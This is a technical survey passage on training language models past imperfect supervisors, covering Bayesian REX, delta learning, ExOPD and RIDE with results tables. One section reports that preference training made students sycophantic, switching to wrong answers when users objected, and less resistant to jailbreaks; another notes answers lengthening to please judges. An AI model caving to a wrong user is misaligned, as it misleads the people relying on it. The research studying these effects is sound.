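If several reward functions fit the ranking, one response is to keep them all and see where they disagree. Bayesian REX, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, does this with 200,000 reward functions. It trains a network to summarise each moment of a game as 64 features, then samples sets of weights on those features, drawing a set more often the better it explains the ranking. A student trained on the average of these reward functions beat the best demonstration on all five Atari games tested, and beat T-REX on three.

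The sample also gives a range of predicted rewards for any player. On Beam Rider, a player that does nothing had an average predicted reward of 102.5, compared with at most 57.6 for four partly trained agents, because it survived until the game timed out. But its 5th percentile was −1,557, while theirs were all positive. Some reward functions that fitted the ranking gave doing nothing a very low reward, and this disagreement showed that the high average was misleading.

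On Breakout, the same check gave the wrong answer. The table shows the predictions before and after the researchers added two ranked recordings, one of the student playing and one of an idle player.

| Player | True score | Average before | 5th percentile before | Average after | 5th percentile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained agent | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Bayesian REX student | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
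| Idle player | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the ranking included two extra judgements, a cautious developer who went by the 5th percentile would have chosen the idle player over a student that scored 401. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the ranking contained no evidence about whether clearing the upper rows of bricks was good. Uncertainty rises whenever a student leaves the demonstrated range, whether it is improving or going wrong. The two extra judgements covered behaviour outside that range, and adding them changed the developer's choice.

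### Work since 2025

Newer methods use T-REX as a component or a baseline. *TROFI* (2025) ranks part of a set of recordings, fits a T-REX reward to that part and uses the reward to label the rest. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) uses T-REX as its baseline from the methods designed to beat the demonstrator.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a ranking method can learn the wrong goal even when one demonstrator is perfect. In the paper's example, only the first of three actions is right. One demonstrator always takes it, two almost always take the second action, and one always takes the third. The ranking places each of the first three demonstrators above the last, but doesn't compare those three with one another. If the rewards for the three actions can't be negative and must sum to one, the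 T-REX loss is lowest when the second action gets all the reward, since that best explains two of the three comparisons. A student trained on this reward never takes the right action.

In their alternative, the developer specifies a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator is within its limit. In the example, stating that the first demonstrator is perfect is enough to identify the right action.

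The method can also combine knowledge from demonstrators who are all poor in different ways. In a grid world with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best route scored below the maximum under the learned reward. This gap fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20, while a standard method stayed at about 0.55. The demonstrators were not ranked by quality, so the gain came from pooling their knowledge. In a test with a small language model and five arithmetic tools, the learned reward scored a correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. However, the limits may be hard to know in practice.

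The method in *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) needs neither limits nor a ranking. It trains a network to guess which demonstrator each action came from. The researchers tested it on six demonstrators, which they created by mixing recordings from a good agent and a poor one in different, undisclosed shares. Because the demonstrators differ only in their share of good actions, the network's guesses separate the actions into two kinds, much as a classifier can be trained on two sets of images with different shares of positives. The data can't show which kind is good, so an expert has to check a few actions. The main experiments used five checked actions, and one worked about as well.

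In the harder test, only 5 to 15 per cent of each demonstrator's actions were good. The approximate figures in the second and fourth columns follow from the average scores that Pan and colleagues report for their data.

| Robot | Best demonstrator | Student | Good agent in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,100 | 5,932 | 6,800 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,800 | 7,335 | 15,900 |
| Swimmer | 86 | 195 | 340 |
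| Walker2d | 1,300 | 2,962 | 5,600 |

The student beat every demonstrator by finding the good actions among the bad ones, but it never did better than the agent that had supplied those good actions. When the shares of good actions ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, the student was, by the same calculation, worse than the best demonstrator on all four robots, though only slightly on Ant and Swimmer.

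## Preference pairs from two weak models

The demonstrators in a ranking can also be language models. In the simplest case, a weak model and a weaker one answer the same prompts, and the student trains to prefer the weak model's answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, call this delta learning, after the difference ("delta") in quality between the two answers. They found that it can improve a student that already matches or outperforms the better supervisor, even where imitating the same answers makes the student worse.

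The developer picks two models from one family and always counts the larger model's answer as the better one, without anyone judging the individual answers.

The student usually learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each pair has a chosen answer and a rejected one. Let Δ_chosen and Δ_rejected be the amounts by which training has raised the student's log-probability of each. The loss for the pair is

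−log [1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected)))],

so it falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. The T-REX loss in the previous section has the same form, with a reward in place of βΔ. A smaller β lets the student move further from where it started.

We can work out where this leads. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out which reward best explains the labels when one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, a form of the implicit reward that the next section covers. With unlimited data, a fully flexible student would therefore end at

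log p_new = log p_old + (1/β) log p_better − (1/β) log p_worse + a constant.

The student has weight 1, the better supervisor 1/β and the worse supervisor −1/β. These weights sum to one, so this is an affine combination of the three models. The step starts from the student rather than the better supervisor, so the supervisors don't have to be as good as the student.

Suppose the right answer is "yes", and the student gives it a probability of 80 per cent, the better supervisor 70 per cent and the worse one 60 per cent. Imitating the better supervisor would lower the student's probability to 70 per cent. The formula raises it to 86 per cent with β = 1, and to 99.7 per cent with β = 0.1. In practice, the learning rate and the number of training steps also limit how far the student moves.

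### Tests with reversed pairs

Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on the number of bold headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Their student was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (3B), which wrote 5.9 headings per answer. They trained copies of it on answers with fixed numbers of headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
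| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training a model to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two made it write far more headings than any answer in the data, although training it to imitate either kind of answer made it write fewer. Reversing the preference lowered the number of headings, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it. The direction of the change therefore came from the difference between the paired answers, not from preference training itself.

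The same test shows that the step size can be far too large. The student averaged 81.1 headings, which corresponds to λ = 79.1 on the line through 2 and 3, and had begun to turn nearly every word into a heading. The pairs contained evidence that three headings are better than two, but no example of an answer with too many. Imitation also overshot when the examples had nine headings, but by much less.

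The effects on general ability were smaller. The next table gives average scores on eight standard benchmarks. In the first two rows, the answers came from older models weaker than the student. In the last row, the student learned to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model.

| Student and pairs | Before | Imitating the chosen answers | Preferring the chosen answers | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
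| Llama 3B, older models' answers | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | – |
| Llama 8B, older models' answers | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | – |
| Llama 8B, its own answers over a 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

The last row is the cleanest test, because no answer in the training pairs was better than what the student could already write. The student gained only 0.4 points, but reversing the pairs lowered its score by 0.7 points.

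### An 8B student with a 3B supervisor

The main experiment used Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for turning a Llama base model into an assistant. The student was an 8B model that had been through the recipe's imitation stage but not its preference stage. In the original recipe, models of up to 72B write the answers for the preference stage, and GPT-4o scores them for about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced these models and GPT-4o with two small models. The results are averages over 11 benchmarks.

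| Preference pairs | Better supervisor | Worse supervisor | Student afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Tülu 3's own preference data | Large models, judged by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

With the best pair, the student scored 5.9 points higher than its better supervisor and about the same as with the original recipe. Even the two smallest Qwen models, both far weaker than the student, raised its score by 2.1 points.

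The λ = 1 control here trains the student to imitate the better supervisor. Imitating a Qwen model's answers helped only if that model was stronger than the student, and training on preference pairs that favored the 3B model's answers helped more than imitating even the 72B model's. However, the student had already imitated stronger sources in its earlier training, so more imitation may have had little to add.

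Model size was a good enough label for the pairs. GPT-4o's choices matched it on 80.5 per cent of them, and the student scored 62.9 when trained on GPT-4o's labels, compared with 63.4 when trained on the size labels.

Geng and colleagues then formed all 21 pairs from seven Qwen models between 0.5B and 72B, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The student's score rose with the quality gap between the paired answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers also stopped helping much once they came from a model as good as the student.

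Training on two of the pairs, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the student worse than before. Its log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training. The DPO loss doesn't prevent this. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected answer's by 30, the difference has grown by 20 and the loss goes down. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is most harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, since training then makes good answers rarer.

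### Why the difference can point towards the truth

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning can work in logistic regression, a simple yes/no classifier. Each question is a list of d numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. A model is a list of d weights, pictured as an arrow, and it answers "yes" when the question's direction is within 90 degrees of the arrow. The correct answers are determined in the same way by another arrow, the truth. A model's error rate is its angle from the truth divided by 180 degrees, so a model that is 36 degrees off is right 80 per cent of the time.

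The student trains on a simplified preference loss, which is the log-probability of the worse supervisor's answer minus that of the better supervisor's. When the supervisors agree on a question, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. When they disagree, the student moves towards the better supervisor's answer, by an amount that doesn't depend on its current weights. Averaged over all questions, every step points in the same direction,

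v = u_better − u_worse,

where each u is a supervisor's arrow scaled to length one.

Let α be the cosine of the angle between a model and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. The component of v along the truth is α_better − α_worse. This difference is positive whenever one supervisor is better than the other, even if both are poor.

But v also has a sideways part, which comes from the difference between the supervisors' mistakes. The first steps improve the student if

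(α_better − α_worse)(1 − α_student²) > α_student × overlap.

The left side is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student approaches the truth. The overlap is the dot product of the sideways parts of v and the student's vector, with the student's vector scaled to unit length. It is positive when training pushes the student further into mistakes it already makes.

In a two-dimensional example, training can raise or lower the student's accuracy, depending on where the worse supervisor points. The truth points along 0 degrees. The student, at 36 degrees, is right 80 per cent of the time, and the better supervisor, at 54 degrees, is right 70 per cent of the time. The worse supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, so it is at either 72 degrees or −72 degrees. The table shows the student's accuracy, in per cent, as training adds multiples of v to its arrow.

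| Multiples of v added | Worse supervisor at 72° | Worse supervisor at −72° |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 63.8 |
| 4 | 99.7 | 57.9 |
| 10 | 92.8 | 56.2 |
| No limit | 85.0 | 55.0 |

When the worse supervisor is at 72 degrees, all three models err on the same side and the worse supervisor errs furthest, so moving away from it corrects the student. Negative weights helped in forecasting under much the same condition, when the weaker forecaster made the same mistakes as the better one, but larger. When the worse supervisor is at −72 degrees, v points mostly towards the student's own mistake. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case applies.

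Training also has to stop in time. Even in the good case, accuracy peaks and then falls to 85 per cent, because the student's original weights matter less and less and its arrow ends up parallel to v. The theorem gives a suitable number of steps, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the truth, because it depends on both sides of the condition above.

Failure becomes less likely in many dimensions because sideways directions chosen at random are almost at right angles to one another. Geng and colleagues calculate that, for models with the accuracies in the example, at least 90 per cent of supervisor pairs would improve the student if there are more than 2,000 dimensions. But the improvement can be tiny. If all the sideways parts are exactly at right angles, the same geometry gives a peak accuracy of 80.2 per cent. Training for about twice as long returns the student to 80 per cent,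 and endless training lowers it to 57. The theorem explains how two poor supervisors can help a better student, but unrelated mistakes of this kind wouldn't produce a gain of six points.

### Olmo 3: a supervisor that imitation had exhausted

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning in its open models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers wanted to improve models that reason at length before they answer. Training their student further to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse. They then paired Qwen3 32B's answers with those of Qwen3 0.6B, chosen because it was much weaker, and this made answers from the larger model useful again. These are some of the results for the 32B student.

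| Test | Before | After | Better supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 90.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 67.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 75.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 86.5 |

Here the better supervisor, Qwen3 32B, was better than the student at most things. After the preference stage, the student led it on four of 17 tests, and had already led on two of those. So the method helped the student keep learning from a supervisor it could no longer usefully imitate, but rarely took the student past that supervisor.

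The developers also found that stopping early mattered. They chose the learning rate and the number of pairs by scores on their evaluation suite, so true answers helped set the step size. For a companion set of models that answer without long reasoning, they added pairs that a language-model judge picked from the responses of a larger pool of models, and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

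### Which differences does the student learn?

DPO's target log-ratio reflects every difference between the two supervisors, including their faults. Blank and colleagues studied one such fault, giving in to a user who is wrong. They asked models factual questions the models could answer correctly, had the user object, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12 to 32 per cent during the preference stage.

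Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained the student only on pairs from these two models, it gave in 35 per cent of the time. When they reversed the same pairs, it gave in 0.6 per cent of the time. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of supervisors, the logarithm of the ratio between the supervisors' rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in how often the students gave in.

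Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4 per cent of the examples were multi-turn conversations, and the chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones did. Removing the 60,000 examples that looked most responsible for the problem made little difference, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

The student also became less safe in Geng and colleagues' main experiment. Its average resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7 per cent. They suspect that the safety gap between the two Qwen models was in the wrong direction, since the 3B model resisted less often than the 1.5B one, at 57.6 per cent against 71.1. That can't be the whole explanation, because the student's resistance still fell to 82.0 per cent with the Llama pair, in which the larger model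 was more resistant. Tülu 3's own data lowered the figure to 79.1 per cent, so the prompts that all these datasets share may be partly responsible.

Harmless habits can do damage too, by giving the student an easy way to tell the answers apart. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how easy. Suppose the better supervisor shows some habit in a share p_better of its answers and the worse one in a share p_worse. If the models write their answers independently, a rule that looks only at the habit picks the chosen answer with probability

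½ + ½ |p_better − p_worse|.

If one model uses bullet points in 90 per cent of its answers and the other in 30 per cent, a rule based only on bullet points can identify which model wrote an answer 80 per cent of the time. Collecting more preference pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because every pair has the same bias. For one pair of models that Curci and colleagues examined, formatting alone perfectly separated the two models' answers to school mathematics problems.

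They then used the same prompts to compare data from single pairs of models with judge-ranked data from many models. The judged data improved all six students, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. Pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B improved three of them, by at most 1.6 points, and made the other three worse, by 0.7 to 3.0. The prompts had originally been designed for a seventh student, which gained 4.8 points from the judged data and lost 0.1 on average over five different pairs. Answers from nine models without a judge improved on the average single pair for three of the four students tested, but still fell well short of the judged data.

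This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that a single pair matched judged data for both the Tülu student and a 7B Olmo 2 model. Curci and colleagues didn't test the pair that had worked best before. In that pair, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, whereas Qwen3 4B's answers were longer than its partner's 82 per cent of the time. Length can't explain everything, since the Olmo 2 pairs had almost no length bias and did no better with the seventh student. Also, most of the new students were finished chat models, which may have had less to gain.

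A student can improve from preference pairs even when the chosen answer is wrong. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B reasoning model on pairs of mathematical solutions from a single 4B model. The student started at about 71.1 per cent in mathematics and finished between 71.9 and 73.0. It improved with all four combinations of right and wrong answers, including pairs in which the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But if a pair helps in either order, some of the gain may have little to do with which answer is better.

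Their other experiments support the first reading. They kept a 3B model as the worse supervisor and made the better one steadily stronger. Scores in mathematics, the subject of the training problems, hardly changed, but scores in science and programming rose. The gap between a judge's ratings of the two supervisors widened on every aspect of reasoning quality. Selecting the pairs with the largest gap in step coherence (how well each step follows from the last) was most consistently the best method. Training on at most 5,000 selected pairs matched or beat training on all 16,500.

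A larger model in the same family can also be a misleading supervisor. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used pairs from several families of smaller search models to train Qwen3 8B to search for information. Pairs from four families helped, but pairs from a fifth, ZeroSearch, lowered the student's score on one set of questions by 1.3 points. ZeroSearch models learn with a simulated search engine that makes the task progressively harder. Sun and colleagues suspect that the 7B and 3B versions faced different levels of difficulty during training and so differ in ways unrelated to quality.

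Even helpful pairs could make the student one-sided. After training on pairs from the Search-R1 family, the student adapted its searches in 89 per cent of answers, up from 24, but checked its information in only 5 per cent, down from 57. Pairs from Qwen3 had roughly the opposite effect. Sun and colleagues trained a separate set of small add-on weights for each family and merged them. The merged student adapted its searches in 57 per cent of answers and checked its information in 61 per cent. Merging four families raised the average search score from 50.7 before training to 58.0. The best single family reached 53.7, and training on all the pairs together reached only 52.8.

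### New skill, or skill the student already had?

The Tülu student beat its better supervisor by 5.9 points on average, but the two had started level, with different strengths. The student led on four of the 11 benchmarks before training and on seven afterwards. The three it gained were school mathematics (GSM8K), truthfulness (by half a point) and chat. Chat alone, where a language model compares the answers, accounted for over a third of the average gain.

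The last column of the next table shows Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta built from the same base model with its own training.

| Benchmark | Student before | Student after | Better supervisor | Meta's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.0 | 83.4 | 77.7 | 83.7 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 31.2 | 42.6 | 63.1 | 43.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.5 | 71.8 |
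| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.3 | 78.6 | 64.0 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 79.8 | 81.7 | 87.4 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 46.8 | 57.7 | 57.2 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.2 | 36.1 | 17.8 | 24.9 |

In mathematics, programming and following instructions, the student trained with delta learning performed almost exactly as well as Meta's own trained version of the same base model. This suggests that much of the ability was easy to bring out of the base model, and that the preference pairs helped to do so. Meta's version, which had less left to bring out, is the 8B Llama model that gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points in the earlier tests.

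The results on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, fit the same explanation. The two Qwen supervisors scored 15.7 and 15.4, about half the student's 29.6, yet the student rose to 31.7. It is unlikely to have learned the extra facts from supervisors that scored so much lower. The student is most likely to have gained new skill on MATH, where the better supervisor scored twice as high, but it remained far below that supervisor after training.

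Sun and colleagues' results look like stronger evidence at first, because Qwen3 8B is a finished model and all the supervisors they selected were weaker. Its average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose by 4.7 points with one pair of DeepSeek-R1 models, and by 6.8 when they merged the results from three pairs. However, the developers of Olmo 3 also tested Qwen3 8B, without further training, and let it write up to 32,768 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per answer.

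| Qwen3 8B | MATH | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before delta learning | 81.5 | 42.1 | 78.5 |
| After the best single pair | 87.2 | 46.5 | 81.8 |
| After merging three pairs | 89.6 | 48.8 | 83.1 |
| No delta learning, tested for *Olmo 3* | 95.1 | 57.7 | 85.4 |

The two teams' tests are not identical, but the untrained model's lead in the last row is large, especially on GPQA. Delta learning may have recovered part of what Qwen3 8B could already do when it could reason at length.

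## Distilling past the teacher

A preference pair shows a student only which of two answers is better. A developer who can run both supervisors and read the probability each gives to every token can also show the student how much the supervisors differ. In distillation, a student learns from the probabilities of another model, called the teacher.

In the older form of distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. This text rarely contains the student's own mistakes, so the student gets little practice recovering from them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. Training makes the student more likely to write tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student did, and less likely to write the rest. A student that learned this perfectly would copy the teacher, which corresponds to λ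 = 1.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced ExOPD in *Learning beyond Teacher*, changing the objective so that a perfect learner would end up past the teacher.

### From copying to extrapolating

Let s, t and r be the probabilities that the student, the teacher and a reference model give to an answer. The reference is usually the model that the teacher was before its last stage of training. On-policy distillation maximises the average of

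log t − log s

over the answers that the student writes. The average is highest, at zero, when the student matches the teacher. Adding and subtracting log r changes nothing:

(log t − log r) − (log s − log r).

The first bracket is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that the teacher finds more likely than the reference model does. The second bracket, averaged over the student's answers, measures how far the student has moved from the reference model, and it acts as a penalty. Plain distillation is therefore a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward and the penalty have equal weight. ExOPD multiplies the reward by λ, and collecting terms gives

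λ(log t − log r) − (log s − log r) = [λ log t + (1 − λ) log r] − log s.

This is the plain objective again, with the square bracket in place of log t. The ideal student is now

log s = λ log t + (1 − λ) log r − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. So λ is the extrapolation weight, and the target is the weighted geometric mean from the first section.

Suppose the reference model gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time, the teacher gives it 45 per cent of the time, and there is only one possible wrong answer. At λ = 1.25, the right answer scores 0.45^1.25 / 0.20^0.25 = 0.551 and the wrong one scores 0.55^1.25 / 0.80^0.25 = 0.501. Rescaling these scores to sum to 1 gives the right answer a probability of about 52 per cent. It is now more likely than the wrong one, so the student's best decision changes. Extrapolation could not change that decision when the supervisors'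 yes/no errors were random.

The result depends on the teacher's starting point as well as its current performance. The table gives the probability of the right answer on three questions on which the teacher is equally good.

| Effect of the teacher's training | Reference | Teacher | λ = 1.25 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 20% | 45% | 52% | 60% | 73% |
| Changed nothing | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
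| Did harm | 60% | 45% | 41% | 38% | 31% |

In the last row, the teacher's error rate rose from 40 to 55 per cent during training. At λ = 1.25, the student's rises further, to 59 per cent. The middle row shows a shared error, which no λ can remove.

Real answers run to thousands of tokens, so ExOPD works token by token. The training signal for each token is

(log t − log s) + (λ − 1)(log t − log r),

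where the probabilities now refer to that token, given the text before it. When the student has caught up with the teacher, the first bracket is zero but the second still pushes it onward. This version ignores the effect of each token on later ones, as most on-policy distillation does.

The name "implicit reward" comes from the theory behind DPO. Suppose reinforcement learning starts from the reference model and maximises a reward minus β times the distance from that model. The ideal trained model satisfies log t = log r + reward/β + a constant, so the log-ratio gives the reward up to scale and a constant. ExOPD's target is then the model that the same training would produce with a penalty of β/λ instead of β. At λ = 1.25, the penalty is one-fifth smaller. But Yang and colleagues trained their teachers without a penalty. Their log-ratio still measures what training changed, but the theory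 doesn't guarantee that it is proportional to the reward.

### Forerunners

Researchers had used the same subtraction before, to choose words and to edit networks. Contrastive decoding, which Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, involves no training and favours tokens that are much more likely under a strong model than under a weak one. This can favour rare, nonsensical tokens. If the strong model gives a nonsensical token a probability of 0.4 per cent and the weak one gives it 0.001 per cent, then at λ = 2 the token scores 0.004² / 0.00001 = 1.6. A sensible token to which both models give 50 per cent scores only 0.5. Contrastive decoding therefore considers only tokens that are reasonably likely under the strong model, for example at least a tenth as likely as its top token.

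*Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extrapolates the model's weights instead. Its method, ExPO, draws a line from a chat model's weights before preference training to its weights after, and continues further along that line, with λ between 1.1 and 1.5. This raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores of all twelve models tested, by 0.3 to 4.5 points.

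ExPO could also replace some of the training. A model trained on a fifth of the preference data scored 12.9 per cent, and extrapolation raised this to 21.3 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for a model trained on all the data. With two-fifths of the data, a small step made answers much longer without a matching gain in quality, probably because the model had learned to produce the longer answers its judges preferred. The method also failed on pairs of models that developers had trained separately. Zheng and colleagues used an outside reward model to choose the step size, λ, rather than deriving it from the two models alone.

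### Training data from a contrast

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (ICML 2026) uses contrastive decoding to generate training data for a larger model. The researchers first trained a 3B chat model on preferences, using a reward model to choose the better and worse answers. They then generated new answers from the contrast between the model before and after this training, and trained a 7B or 8B student to imitate them. In a second stage, they trained the student to prefer the contrastive answers to its own.

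The contrast gave the later model a weight of 1 and the earlier one a weight of −0.5 for Qwen and −0.6 for Llama. These weights don't sum to one, but the method always takes the highest-scoring token, so only their ratio matters. They are equivalent to λ = 2 for Qwen and λ = 2.5 for Llama, which are much larger steps than those in ExOPD. The researchers chose the weights by trying several values, and allowed only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token.

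The table gives average win rates against older GPT-4 models on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before preference training | 22.8 | 21.8 |
| Small model after preference training | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| Large student at the start | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Large student after imitating the small model's ordinary answers | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Large student after imitating the contrastive answers | 48.0 | 36.7 |
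| Large student after both stages | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Students gained almost nothing from imitating the small model's ordinary answers, which is the λ = 1 control. Imitating its contrastive answers added 12.1 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Llama, and both students surpassed their supervisors. The small models could also learn from their own contrastive answers. The small Qwen model scored 42.4 this way, compared with 37.8 from ordinary preference training. The method also worked across model families, and a 7B Qwen student scored 51.7 with a Llama supervisor.

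The training behind these gains made the students' answers more appealing to a judge but didn't add measurable knowledge. After both stages, neither student's score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics had changed by as much as one point.

Image generators can use a similar contrast without training the larger model. In *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026) combine the outputs of three models at each step: the larger model with weight 1, a small model after reinforcement learning with weight w, and the same small model before it with weight −w. The result can score higher than the small trained model. The weights are much like those in delta learning, where the step starts from the student.

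### Students that beat their teachers

Yang and colleagues tested ExOPD on Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. They used reinforcement learning to train two teachers from it, one in mathematics and one in programming, and used the original model as both student and reference. With λ between 0 and 1, the student's accuracy and answer length fell between those of the original model and the teacher. At λ = 1.25, the student beat its teacher in both subjects. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the student learning to favor tokens with extreme log-ratios, some of which are extreme only by chance.

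They also trained one student on both teachers, using the mathematics teacher for mathematics problems and the programming teacher for programming. The next table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions and three programming tests. The last two columns show results from repeating the experiment with teachers that had 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500 in mathematics and 300 in programming.

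| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Mathematics, longer-trained teacher | Programming, longer-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before | 15.4 | 52.4 | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for the subject | 46.0 | 61.2 | 51.9 | 63.1 |
| One teacher, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 62.9 |
| One teacher, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 | 52.2 | 64.3 |
| Both teachers, λ = 1 | 46.4 | 60.6 | 51.9 | 62.0 |
| Both teachers, λ = 1.25 | 47.7 | 62.0 | 52.5 | 64.4 |

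With the original teachers, the student trained on both at λ = 1.25 beat each teacher on every test in that teacher's subject. Extrapolation added 0.5 to 2.4 points over the λ = 1 control. The student may have won only because the teachers stopped training too early. Yang and colleagues gave the mathematics teacher another 100 steps, which raised its score from 46.0 to 46.9, still below the 48.0 that the ExOPD student reached in 50 steps. But the teacher trained for 1,200 steps reached 51.9, and a student extrapolated from it scored only 0.3 points higher in mathematics. In that subject, ExOPD seems to have provided some of the gain that further training of the teacher would have.

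Smaller students still scored well below a larger teacher. With a 30B teacher that scored 59.7 in mathematics, a 4B student scored 42.6 after plain distillation and 45.3 after ExOPD, while a 1.7B student scored 23.1 and 25.4. The reference model was the student before distillation, so the log-ratio reflected both the effect of the teacher's training and the difference between a large model and a small one. In another test, with 4B teachers and a 1.7B student, using the teacher's earlier version as the reference gave better results in both subjects. This requires access to that earlier version, which developers often don't release.

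### Output probabilities or hidden states

Other groups have had less success with ExOPD. In September 2026, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, reported that it fell below the teacher on all four pairs of models they tried. Their alternative, RIDE, extrapolates hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer before it arrives at token probabilities. They run the teacher and its earlier version on the text that the student has just written. At every layer, the student's target is

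λ × (teacher's hidden state) + (1 − λ) × (earlier version's hidden state),

and training reduces the squared distance to it. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems. Both extrapolating methods used λ = 1.25.

| Student | Before | Teacher | Output probabilities, λ = 1 | ExOPD | Hidden states, λ = 1 | RIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
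| Qwen3 4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 10.9 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 17.3 | 18.3 |

RIDE scored higher than the teacher on every pair, but on three pairs the margin was less than half a point, and repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of about one point. It is therefore safer to say that RIDE matched the teachers. Its lead over the λ = 1 control is clearer, at 1.0 to 4.1 points.

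The fourth column makes ExOPD's failure harder to interpret. On three of the four pairs, even plain distillation from output probabilities left the student worse than it started, so extrapolation can't be the whole cause. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, plain distillation reproduced the teacher almost exactly. One difference is that Yang and colleagues averaged each update over 1,024 answers, while Li and colleagues averaged over 16. Averaging over 64 times as many answers cuts random noise by a factor of about eight, which may matter a great deal if noise is the problem, as Li and colleagues argue.

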